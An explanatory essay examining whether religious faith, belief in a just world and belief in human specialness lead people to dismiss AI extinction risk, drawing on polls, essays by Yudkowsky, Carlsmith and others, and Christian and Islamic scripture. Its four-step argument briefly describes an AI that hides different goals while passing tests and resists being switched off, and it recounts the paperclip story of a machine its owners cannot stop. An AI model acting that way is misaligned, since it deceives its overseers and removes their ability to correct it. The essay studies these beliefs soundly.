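# Why people resist the idea that AI could cause human extinction: religious belief, the just-world belief and beliefs about human specialness

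## The claim and the three beliefs behind it

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence systems cause the death of all humans. Some researchers and some people who build these systems take the risk seriously, while many others, including experts, consider it impossible or negligible. Much of the disagreement is about the technology, but some people who worry about the risk think that others also dismiss it before considering it, because human extinction conflicts with what they already believe about God, karma, justice or the human place in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, made a version of this claim in an essay about living in a universe that no God watches over.

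According to this "worldview explanation", people resist the idea that AI could cause human extinction partly because they are religious, believe the world is just, or believe humans are special. "Resistance" here includes thinking that the risk is zero or negligible, and also saying that extinction is possible without letting that affect one's judgement or actions. The word does not imply that these people are wrong, since a devout person may have excellent technical reasons for doubt.

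### The argument in four steps

The case for extinction risk comes in many versions. A short one runs as follows.

1. Machines come to exceed human abilities, including the ones that give humans control over their surroundings, such as planning, persuasion and scientific research.
2. The goals of these machines are not reliably ours. Developers shape a system through training, without writing its aims down line by line, and a system that behaves well in tests may still have learned to pursue something else.
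3. Humans lose the power to correct the machines. A system that is switched off cannot reach its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the switching off, and a system abler than people may succeed. If it then has other uses for the land and energy that people live on, people die.
4. Nothing outside humanity steps in. No god, cosmic law or other power halts the process while there are still people to save.

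Secular writers seldom state the last step, because they take it for granted.

The argument needs all four steps, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened: P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. Suppose, for illustration, that someone chooses 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.18. If she becomes more optimistic about the goals of machines and lowers the second number to 0.1, the result falls to about 0.04, and bad news from a laboratory could raise it again. If she instead keeps the first three numbers but is certain that God would prevent the end of humanity, the fourth number is zero, so the product is zero whatever happens in any laboratory. A less certain faith that lowers the fourth number only to 0.5 has a much smaller effect, giving 0.1.

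### Where each belief enters

Human specialness is the belief that humans have abilities, an inner life or a destiny that no machine could share or end. A hospice nurse holds a version of it if she says that a chatbot will never comfort dying patients because only a person can comfort anyone. The belief conflicts with the step on which machines exceed human abilities, some versions more directly than others. Someone who thinks no machine could have judgement or creativity rejects that step outright, but someone who thinks only that machines will never feel anything could still accept it, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without having feelings.

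Doubt about this step is common but hard to measure. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. Of these, 54% thought it at least somewhat likely or already true, and 27% thought it not very likely or not likely at all. Yet in October 2025, 61% of 1,770 US adults told Yahoo and YouGov that AI would probably go on improving but never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central (2025) reported. The two majorities are hard to reconcile, and some people probably agree with whichever statement a pollster gives them. The doubt looks firmer on particular tasks. In the 2026 poll, 58% rated AI worse than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and 56% expected it still to be worse in ten years. These polls don't show people's reasons, because a belief in human specialness and a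 low opinion of current software lead to the same answer.

Providence is the belief that God guides or limits what happens in the world. For example, a man who misses a flight that later crashes might thank God for the traffic jam that delayed him. Karma is the belief that good and bad deeds bring matching consequences, in this life or a later one. A shopkeeper who believes in it might return a lost wallet and expect some good to come back to her. Both beliefs conflict with the step in the argument that nothing outside humanity will intervene. God could intervene to prevent extinction. Karma doesn't require a rescuer, but it ties what happens to people to what they have done, so an extinction that killed kind and cruel people alike would seem to violate it.

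Neither belief rules out extinction by itself, since God might will the end and humanity might have earned it. Someone who rejects the fourth step on religious grounds must also hold that God wants human life on Earth to continue, or that humanity's deeds do not merit its destruction. Many Americans do not seem to assume the first of these. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 62% called an act of God at least somewhat likely to bring it about, against 44% for AI. (In everyday English an act of God can also be a flood, which may have raised the figure.)

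The just-world belief is the often unstated belief that people generally get what they deserve. For example, after a burglary a neighbour asks whether the family had left a window open. If they had, careful people can go on feeling safe. Unlike a believer in karma, who can usually explain the doctrine, the neighbour might well reject the principle if someone stated it.

The just-world belief bears on the argument's conclusion rather than its steps, because none of the steps is about what anyone deserves. The death of everyone, infants included, would be undeserved, so it seems wrong and then comes to seem unlikely. Someone who reasons this way may give each of the four steps a fair probability and the conclusion almost none, which is inconsistent because the conclusion's probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. More often, presumably, the person goes back over the steps and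 finds one of them weaker than it had looked.

### Three forms of resistance

Someone who says AI cannot cause human extinction is putting the probability at zero. Either a firm belief in providence or a firm belief that no machine can match a human mind would lead a person to that view.

People who say that human extinction from AI is "too unlikely to matter" accept that it has some probability but dismiss it. Many reach this view on technical grounds, by multiplying several modest probabilities, and a belief about God or justice might only lower one of them. The view also includes a judgement about stakes. A person can ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a suitcase, but the same chance of a plane crash is far too high.

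Some people say extinction may happen and carry on as before. A woman might put the chance at one in five, yet choose her career, her pension and her vote as she would if it were zero. This may be reasonable, since there may be nothing useful she can do. But she may also feel, despite her estimate, that somebody will prevent it. If a worldview affects people in this way, asking them for a probability won't reveal it.

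### How many people accept the risk

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who accept the risk ranged from 27% to 73%, largely because the pollsters asked about different things. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the lowest from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll by the magazine The Argument. The other polls are the YouGov poll of spring 2026; an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*; and a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers the Politico poll in English, and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian news report, gives the full breakdown of answers.

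| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Interfax, The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% serious, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none, 15% don't know |
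| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat, 18% not sure |
| The Pulse of NH | October 2026; US adults | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

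Timing explains some of the difference between the poll results. Public First did its fieldwork while current and former employees of Anthropic, an AI company, were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, and Quinnipiac released its figures two weeks later.

Two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025 show the effect of wording more clearly. In late June, 43% of 1,112 US adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2025). In mid-August, YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick from a list up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction". Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war (YouGov, 2025). These were separate samples and not a randomised test, but both came from the same panel less than two months apart, and the 27-point gap is far larger than the margin of error of about four points.

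The two questions differ in several ways. People can pick only three causes from the list, which also includes nuclear war and climate change, so they can leave AI out and still fear it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, noted in 2023 that respondents asked about "concern" may be reporting how probable they find extinction, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A list also reminds people of AI. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name three likely causes of extinction without a list, an estimated 9% named AI, against about 17% in earlier YouGov polling that had offered it as an option. The researchers speculated that people may not think of AI unprompted, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

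Outright denial is rare. In the Politico poll, 7% saw no risk and 15% saw a very small one, so the first two forms of resistance cover at most about a fifth of Americans. Another 15% were undecided. Jain's figures are closer to the remaining form. Only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues. Of those who called extinction likely, more than nine in ten, or 25% of all voters, did not place AI among their top two.

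This is weaker evidence of indifference than Jain's title suggests, because an issue can rank fifth with voters and still change how they act. Opinions on policy do reflect the risk, with 48% of respondents in the Politico poll wanting AI development to pause. But people give up nothing by stating an opinion, and none of these polls measured behavior. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on belief in God or a just world, which is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

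### What it would take to show a cause

According to the worldview explanation, people resist the idea that AI could cause human extinction because of what they believe. Three kinds of evidence would support this causal claim.

If one of these beliefs makes people resist the idea, people who hold it should resist more than people who do not. The correlation found so far looks weak. Clearer Thinking tried to predict how concerned people are about AI from their personal characteristics and could account for only 8% of the variation. Spirituality and being a woman were the only notable predictors, and both had very modest effects. The measure covered sixteen concerns about AI, so the result is limited evidence about extinction in particular.

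The direction of a correlation can also depend on the question asked. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. In YouGov's list question of August 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI, by 18% to 12%, perhaps because 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change. Comparing believers with unbelievers on a single question could mislead in the same way.

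Experiments that vary the belief would give better evidence. A researcher could randomly choose half of a group, strengthen or threaten their belief that the world is just, and then ask everyone about extinction. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in age, politics and knowledge, so a reliable difference in their answers would have to come from the manipulation. However, researchers can't randomly assign faith in God, and a short text read in a laboratory may shift a belief only slightly and for a few minutes.

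Finally, for the claim to hold, other explanations have to fail. Age could be the explanation, since older Americans are both more religious and less concerned. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Knowledge could also explain the difference, since in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 36% of US adults overall were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The influence could even run the other way, if people who dread extinction turn to religion for comfort. And many doubters give reasons about the technology itself, which researchers have collected and sorted, and these may be why they doubt.

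In the United States, politics may be the hardest rival explanation to separate from religion. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Because religious Americans lean conservative, a survey today could find them less worried than other people even if their religion had no influence on their worry. The same survey three years earlier might have found no difference.

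Concern among Americans as a whole has also changed faster than religious belief usually does. When YouGov asked nearly the same question over several years, the share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose to 45% by spring 2026. Beliefs about God or justice are unlikely to have caused those swings, but they could still help explain why some people resist the idea more than others in any given year.

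## Arguments and personal accounts from those who make the claim

People who attribute this resistance to worldview often draw on their own experience. They remember a feeling of safety that they later decided was unjustified, and they suspect that others who dismiss the risk of extinction have the same feeling.

### Yudkowsky's thought experiment

In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky traces a serious mistake he had made to his reluctance to accept that the future could turn out badly. He had lost his faith in God long before, but part of him still expected, without his ever stating it as a belief, that everything would be all right in the end. He devised a thought experiment to rid himself of this expectation.

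Yudkowsky's argument starts from the God he remembered from an Orthodox Jewish childhood, who did not do everything for people. A boy who wanted lemonade had to get it from the refrigerator himself. Yudkowsky considers this reasonable rather than an excuse for an absent God, because good parents also leave things for their children to do. But parents who would let a child burn a finger would not let a car run her over. A loving God might likewise permit much suffering but would step in once things became horrible enough, and Yudkowsky thought the permanent destruction of a mind was well past that point. In his view, someone who says that God is loving but would never act, however bad things became, is protecting the belief from any possible test.

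He then looks for a world in which such a God could not intervene. Conway's Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a cell with three live neighbours becomes or stays live, a cell with two stays as it was, and all other cells become or stay dead. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, so in principle a large enough grid could contain thinking beings. If someone ran the game on a real computer and the beings suffered horribly, God could alter the computer's transistors. But God could not change which patterns the rules produce from a given starting pattern, because that is a mathematical fact.

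In the world that answer describes, each state follows only from the one before it, and no rule requires fairness. People fall ill because viruses happened to evolve, and the illness holds no lesson for them. A Genghis Khan can murder a million people and live more happily than most. His victims, even if they are innocent and call for help, survive only if the right cells happen to be on. Yudkowsky thinks that we live in this world, and that no outcome, including human extinction, is too terrible to happen in it.

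Yudkowsky is writing mainly for atheists, many of whom, he says, still think as if certain things were not allowed. His example is the claim that the Second World War would have happened in much the same way without Hitler. He suspects that people say this because they cannot accept that millions of deaths depended on the hour at which one couple conceived a child. He says others trust democracy or technology in the same way, and assume that these can't lead to anything really bad. He had once felt that human extinction was not allowed. He concludes that anyone who cannot picture even one lawful universe in which the disaster happens isn't "yet ready to argue probabilities".

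In the essay, Yudkowsky hopes that people can one day build the safeguards that the universe lacks, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans. But they would have to build that AI before the safeguards exist, when a single failure could kill everyone.

The thought experiment separates how terrible an event would be from how likely it is, two things people easily confuse. But it proves less than some of Yudkowsky's language suggests. He writes that absolutely anything can happen in a world of rules, when strictly only what the rules produce can happen. In the Game of Life, a cell with four live neighbours never stays on, however good or bad the result would be. The thought experiment shows that an outcome isn't impossible just because it is bad, but not whether physics and engineering allow machines to kill everyone.

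The step from the imagined world to the real one also relies on a resemblance between them that a believer can explain differently. If God would intervene only to stop the end of humanity, history so far would contain just as much unpunished cruelty as it does. Past suffering therefore can't refute a belief in a final rescue. But nobody can test this reply before the event, so it gives an unbeliever no reason to feel safe.

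The Hitler example shows how hard it is to infer a motive from an opinion. A historian might conclude from evidence that military defeat and economic collapse would have brought some other warmonger to power. Yudkowsky says he knew of no such evidence, and his diagnosis depends on there being none. Likewise, a person who says that AI will never kill everyone could be expressing a sense of what is allowed to happen or reporting a conclusion they reached by investigating the question.

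### What the personal accounts add

Luke Muehlhauser, another early writer on AI risk, quotes much of the essay in *No God to Save Us*, a shorter version built around his own loss of faith. As a believer, he had learned that without God there would be no value, purpose, joy or love. After he stopped believing, he regained all of these, but not the security of living under an all-powerful and benevolent ruler. He had once thought that God would prevent human extinction, but he now writes that in a world of physics "human extinction is allowed".

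Muehlhauser describes his trust in the future as an explicit part of his religion, and he lost it when he lost his faith. Yudkowsky stopped believing in God but kept his sense of safety into adulthood. His story therefore gives little support to the simplest version of the worldview explanation, in which believers resist the idea of extinction and unbelievers accept it. A pollster who asked the younger Yudkowsky about God would not have learned about his trust in the future.

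These accounts are good evidence that such trust exists and that a person can have it without noticing, but they cannot show how common it is. They are also not independent, since Muehlhauser had read Yudkowsky and describes his former belief in nearly the same words. Both men are recalling beliefs they now think were mistaken, and people tend to remember such beliefs as neater than they were. One would also need to hear from people who lost their faith and stayed calm about AI, and from people who trust God and worry about AI anyway, but neither group has much reason to write an essay about how God will not save us.

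Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worries about AI, writes in *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024) that when he talks with unconcerned people and begins to see the world as they do, he sometimes feels a tension lift that he had not known he was carrying. But anyone who thinks they are safe will feel this relief, including someone with good reasons for thinking so.

### Distrust that goes beyond God

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about the general attitude behind Yudkowsky's argument. He calls the denial of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God "shallow atheism." A "deep atheist" also withdraws trust from many other things, such as parents, traditions, institutions and nature. Carlsmith's main example of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky.

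As Carlsmith reconstructs it, deep atheism adds two ideas to shallow atheism. The first is a commitment to see things as they are, however unpleasant, and never to favour a hypothesis because it would be nice. The second is a rough argument about what to expect before looking at the evidence. If a good God made everything, then whatever exists has some good in it, but without such a God there is no reason to expect what is real to be good. It is likely to be indifferent rather than malicious. Good things are particular arrangements of matter, and expecting them by default is like expecting to find a sandcastle after shaking a box of sand.

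Yudkowsky also doubts that intelligence alone would make a machine good, because he thinks intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply good ones. Some philosophers hold that reason can discover objective moral truths, so one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and become good without its makers' help. Someone with this trust in reason could doubt the second step of the argument for extinction, which is that the machines' goals would not reliably match ours, even without believing in providence or karma. Carlsmith adds that few of these philosophers actually count on machines to reason their way to goodness.

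Carlsmith shares much of this outlook and thinks theism is false, but he has reservations. He argues that a bare possibility of danger doesn't justify constant vigilance, because vigilance takes time and effort, which have to be weighed against the probability and size of the harm. How far to trust a parent or an institution is a factual question, and an honest inquirer could end up 99.3% confident that all will be well. He thinks Yudkowsky tends to treat people who disagree with him about such facts as though they had failed to be honest with themselves. Carlsmith also grants that the argument about the sand is far from rigorous. It depends on what one values, since if the good were just the absence of suffering, most boxes of sand would already be fine. Evidence about a particular case also soon matters more than any starting assumption.

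A person who expects the universe to be harsh could plausibly misremember a result as harsher than it was, just as an optimist might misremember one as kinder. To illustrate nature's cruelty, Yudkowsky described an experiment in which a biologist selected beetles for small populations, and the adults began eating eggs and larvae. When Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited, its chart showed these beetles eating fewer eggs and larvae than the comparison group did. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind.

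Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argues that people seldom come to trust or distrust the universe through argument. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) writes that parents who lose a child to cancer do not revise their estimate of infant mortality, but they may come to feel that the universe is much more hostile. He distinguishes this feeling from disbelief in God, citing the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who kept believing in God while grieving for his wife but feared that God was evil. Nielsen himself is an atheist with a fairly trusting outlook, which he calls "optimistic cosmism". He holds that the universe doesn't care about people, but that safe places can be built within it, through immune systems and courts of law, for example. He says that the prospect of superintelligence is now testing his optimism. If Nielsen is right, belief in God only loosely predicts whether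 people trust the future, and comparing believers with unbelievers would understate whatever influence that trust has.

### Lists of barriers and friends who avoid the subject

PauseAI, a group that wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI, describes 21 obstacles to taking extinction seriously in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. The list is meant to help supporters be more understanding when they try to persuade people. The worldview explanation appears mainly in one entry, which says that people like to think they are special. According to the entry, most religions have stories in which humans in some way live forever, and people feel that humanity has "plot armor", the protection a main character has because the story needs her. It adds that many people find it hard to accept that a machine could reproduce their intelligence. Another entry says that films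 and novels lead people to expect a happy ending.

PauseAI cites no study in support of these two entries, and the rest of its list offers many other explanations, such as fear of ridicule, deference to what others treat as normal, and a feeling of powerlessness. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in an interview that he had been slow to worry because it is hard on the ego to accept that the work of decades might be very dangerous. His explanation doesn't involve religion or a belief that the world is just. Other entries are closer to reasons for doubt than to obstacles to accepting the risk. For example, all earlier predictions of the end of the world have failed, and most new technologies have done more good than harm. A doubter who mentions these facts may be drawing the wrong conclusion from them, but she is not avoiding the subject.

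A writer who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 as A. Nobody complained mainly that people avoided the subject. He had shown people an essay in which he argued that competition would lead to human extinction by AI. Some joked or changed the subject, and others said only that they had read it. He concluded that most people can't cope with the idea, partly because they need to believe that humanity is special and that life has a meaning. Even he had felt shaky after writing the argument down with the help of an AI system, and he took this as a sign of how unbearable others must find it.

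His friends may well have found the subject unbearable, but they may also have been bored, unconvinced or unwilling to hurt his feelings. A reply such as "Yeah, I read it" fits any of these. He also argued that extinction was inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than that AI could cause it. A friend could reject inevitability and still put the chance of extinction at one in five. And he counted the reply that there are too many unknowns as a defence mechanism. If objections and silence both count as signs that people cannot cope, only agreement could have counted against his explanation.

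In a later post, *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, the same writer, under the username funnyfranco (2025), reported surprising resistance from the AI safety community. This makes the explanation harder to accept, because people in that community discuss human extinction as part of their work and can hardly be put off by dread of the topic. More likely, they did not think extinction was inevitable.

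*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) is one expert's reply to an invitation to write about human resilience in the age of AI. He objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist. The people who wrote the questions may have had the unspoken trust that Yudkowsky describes, or they may have left out extinction because there would be no resilience to study if everyone died.

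### Whether predictions of doom assume an indifferent universe

Believers can point out that the other side makes an assumption too. In *How metaphysical beliefs shape critical aspects of AI*, written shortly before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Jáchym Fibír argues that their prediction depends on physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. He considers physicalism a philosophical belief that goes beyond anything an experiment could show, though scientists often treat it as a finding. He notes that only 52% of philosophers accept it or lean towards it, while 81% of Americans believe in something spiritual beyond the natural world.

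Fibír argues that people should lower their estimate of the risk of extinction if they give any of three possibilities a real chance of being true. If the God of Christianity exists, he might work a miracle to save humanity. If the world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it might step in. If the universe as a whole is conscious, it might steer living things away from disaster. In a reply to a critic, Fibír clarifies that he is claiming only that the possibility of a rescue reduces the expected risk, not that anything would prevent extinction.

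The critic, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a higher power might want humanity gone. Gods destroy most or all of humanity in several mythologies, so it isn't clear whether believing in higher powers should raise or lower the estimate. Fibír conceded that he had assumed none of the plausible alternatives included such a hostile power, but he still thought the most likely ones make people safer.

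The commenter also doubted that physicalism matters much to the prediction. A machine could sterilise the planet whether or not consciousness is physical. David Chalmers, the philosopher whom Fibír cites on the difficulty of explaining consciousness, signed the 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The prediction of extinction requires only the assumption that nothing intervenes to prevent it, which is compatible with belief in souls or in a God who does not intervene in history. Fibír is right, however, that this is an assumption, and giving a rescue some chance is not in itself a mistake in reasoning.

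### From possible to probable

Even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody is watching over humanity, it follows only that extinction is possible, and it might still be very improbable. A meteorite could destroy a particular house tonight, but its owner can reasonably sleep there because the chance is so small.

A simple formula shows how trust in a rescuer and evidence about AI combine. Let g be a person's credence, between 0 and 1, that something beyond human effort would prevent extinction, and let q be the chance that AI causes extinction if nothing does. The overall chance is then

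P = (1 − g) × q.

In the four-step argument, q is the product of the first three probabilities and 1 − g is the fourth. The table works out some cases with numbers that are only illustrative, though the values of q fall within the range that people in the field give. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, and their answers included 10%, 20% and 50%.

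| Credence in a rescue (g) | Overall chance if q is 10% | Overall chance if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that bad news from a laboratory raises q from 10% to 50%. The overall chance becomes five times as large, both for the atheist in the first row and for the person in the third row who is 90% sure of a rescue. Faith short of certainty therefore lowers the estimate, but evidence about AI should still change it in the same proportion as the atheist's. A person who accepts a q of 10% but puts the overall chance below one in a thousand must be more than 99% sure of a rescue. So if someone with moderate faith calls the risk negligible, faith can't be the whole explanation, and that person presumably also thinks q is low.

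Atheists can have a low q too. Setting g to zero makes the overall chance equal to q, and *Beyond the Reach of God* contains no argument about how large q is. Trust in governments or engineers also belongs in q, because their record is evidence for or against that trust. But if someone would trust them whatever their record, that trust works like a high g, and it is the kind of secular faith Yudkowsky had in mind.

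The formula can also include the hostile power that Fibír's critic described. If h is the credence that some power would ensure the machines succeed, the overall chance becomes (1 − g − h) × q + h. With q at 10% and g at 0.5, an h of 0.05 raises the total from 5% to 9.5%, close to the 10% it would be with no higher powers.

Believing that God exists is different from believing that God would prevent extinction. A woman who is 95% sure that God exists, but sees only an even chance that God would stop this particular disaster, has a credence in rescue (g) of about 0.48. If q is 10%, her overall chance of extinction is just over 5%. Some Christian thinkers don't rule out extinction. Stefan Riedener, for example, treats extinction at human hands as a real danger in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, which starts from the thought of Thomas Aquinas.

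Being sure that God will save humanity from extinction (a g of 1) need not make a person idle. The blog post *Christians and effective altruism* points out that such a believer still doesn't know how God will do it. If God works through people, the means might include engineers who take the danger seriously.

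## What religious teachings say about the end of humanity

A believer needs some reason to think that God has promised to save humanity from extinction to be certain that God will. According to the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2017), Christians and Muslims have such a reason, because the doctrines of both religions are "incompatible with the very possibility of human extinction". If Torres is right, the world's two largest religions commit their members to rejecting the claim that AI could cause human extinction before they hear the argument for it.

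### Torres's argument

Torres argues that two doctrines shared by both religions imply that humans will always exist. The first is that every person has an immortal soul, which outlives the body and which God will reunite with a body at the resurrection. The second, on the most common interpretations, is that humanity will finally divide between an eternal heaven and an eternal hell. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, Torres contrasts humans with the dodo. Nothing remained of dodos when the last one died, but according to these doctrines a human who dies goes on to another life and eventually to a remade world. Torres infers that religious people will worry less than others about catastrophes that could kill everyone, and cites a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn in which Christians overwhelmingly did not expect humans to become extinct.

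The two doctrines allow for the death of everyone on Earth, which is the kind of extinction the argument about AI concerns. They rule out extinction only if it means that no human person exists anywhere, in this world or the next. The resurrection of the dead doesn't require anyone to be alive when it begins. If machines killed the last living human in 2050, a Christian could still believe that the victims' souls had survived and that God would raise them on the last day, along with the people who died of plague in 1350.

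Some Christians also reject the doctrine of the immortal soul. UASV Bible's *Hellfire in the Quran* (2026), a polemic against the Islamic view of hell, argues that death ends a person's life completely, that God will annihilate the wicked, and that the righteous will receive eternal life on a restored earth. Others leave the question partly open. According to a text on SermonIndex, the theologian Oosterzee held that God designed the soul for immortal life, but he didn't try to prove that every soul will think and feel forever. These Christians still expect some humans to live eternally, so Torres's conclusion holds for them in its otherworldly sense.

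The last judgement offers a stronger argument for Torres's conclusion than the immortality of the soul does, because it conflicts much more directly with extinction. In the Apostles' Creed, Christians profess that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Paul tells the Thessalonians that some believers will still be alive then, and tells the Corinthians that not everyone will die. If people must be alive when Christ returns, machines can't have killed them all beforehand.

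Theologians haven't always read these passages so literally. Augustine allowed that "the living and the dead" might mean the righteous and the unrighteous. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, thought it more probable that everyone alive at Christ's return will also die, and rise again shortly afterwards. Even on Aquinas's view, people are still alive when Christ returns and the end is God's doing, so a Christian who accepts it could still deny that AI might kill everyone before then.

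### The flood and the last days

In the Bible's best-known promise of survival, God tells Noah after the flood that floodwaters will never again destroy all life (Genesis 9:11). A reader could take this broadly, as a promise that God will never again destroy all life by any means, or narrowly, as a promise about water. The New Testament's second letter of Peter seems to support the narrow reading, since it says that water destroyed the ancient world and that fire awaits the present one. Even on the broad reading, the promise covers only what God will do, and Genesis doesn't settle whether God would also stop humans from destroying themselves.

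Matthew 24:21–22 gives more support to someone who expects God to rescue humanity. Jesus foretells a time of distress so great that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short for the sake of the chosen. If the prophecy is about the whole world, it means that humanity will be in real danger of dying out but God will intervene before that happens. But a few verses earlier Jesus tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains, and many scholars connect the prophecy with the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in the year 70. If the prophecy is about that event, it is no assurance that God would stop AI from killing everyone.

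The Book of Revelation describes enormous disasters that don't kill everyone. In chapter 6, a rider named Death receives power over a quarter of the earth, and in chapter 9, three plagues kill a third of humanity. If both events were literal and the first killed a quarter of all people, half of humanity would survive (¾ × ⅔ = ½). With today's population, about four billion people would die.

Riedener, who argues from Aquinas, doubts that scripture should make Christians confident that humanity will survive. He finds many more passages that suggest a grim end than promise a boundless future. His main example is Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle just before earth and heaven disappear, and he takes this as a sign that humans might exterminate themselves. The example is weaker than he suggests, because God ends the battle and human weapons don't kill everyone. Before the earth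 disappears, fire comes down from heaven and consumes the attackers while they surround the camp of God's people.

Beliefs about the last days can also make people more afraid of AI. Torres mentions fringe Christians who think AI could be a form of the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ expected in the last days. They see a powerful machine as confirmation of what they already believe. They may fear it intensely and still be sure that it won't kill everyone, because they believe Christ will win.

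### Two Christian answers about AI

In Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Tim Groves, a deacon in a small American denomination, concludes that "the sure word of prophecy" guarantees that AI won't destroy humanity. Citing Matthew 24, he expects humanity to come to the brink of extinction, mainly through a political and a religious leader described in Revelation 13, before Christ returns and prevents it. He also believes that human thought depends on a spirit from God, so AI will never replace human intelligence or develop a conscience. But he doesn't think this makes AI safe. He imagines a system that authorises a nuclear strike by imitating somebody's credentials, and he accepts that AI could act against its makers' wishes or contribute to the death of millions.

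Groves's resistance clearly comes from his worldview, because he gives the belief as his reason. He grants a good deal about what machines might do in the four-step argument for extinction, but he is certain that someone will intervene. Bad news from AI laboratories would, if anything, support his wider view, since he expects conditions to become desperate before the rescue.

Dan Wells reaches a similar conclusion in *Is AI the end of the world?*, written for the British Christian charity CARE. He describes several ways AI might cause a disaster and notes that experts disagree about how likely extinction is. But he writes that the end of the world will come only when God decides and is "not going to come through the medium of AI". He therefore says Christians should be thoughtful rather than afraid. He still wants guardrails on AI, because sinful people will misuse any powerful tool.

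Wells says the danger lies in the human heart, not in a rogue supercomputer. One of his own examples doesn't fit this view well. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's owners ask it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything on Earth into paperclips. Nobody in the story wishes anyone harm, but the owners fail to specify what they want and then can't stop the machine. A Christian could call their carelessness or overconfidence sinful, but guardrails against wicked users wouldn't have helped.

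### Islam and Judaism

According to ShiaVault's *A Brief Guide To the Study of Islam*, Muslims and Christians both assume that human destiny lies in God's purposes. But the Qur'an explicitly describes everyone's death. In chapter 39, verse 68, a trumpet sounds and everyone in the heavens and on earth falls dead, apart from those whom God exempts. It sounds again, and the dead stand up for judgement. In chapter 55, too, everyone on earth perishes while God remains. Torres is right that Muslims expect human persons to exist for ever, but Islamic scripture foretells the death of the whole human population.

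As in Christianity, the harder question is whether humanity could end earlier than foretold and by other means. Sahih Muslim, one of the two most respected Sunni collections of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings, contains a saying that the Hour, the end of the world, will come upon the worst of people, so people must still be alive then. In another saying there, God promises Muhammad that no outside enemy will wipe out the Muslim community, even if people attack it from every side, although Muslims may destroy one another. A believer could take some assurance from this, but a machine that people have built may not count as an outside enemy.

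Other texts discourage complacency. Qur'an 35:16 says that God could remove humanity and bring a new creation if he willed. Verse 2:195 forbids people to throw themselves into ruin with their own hands. In a saying that the scholar al-Tirmidhi collected, a man asks Muhammad whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God.

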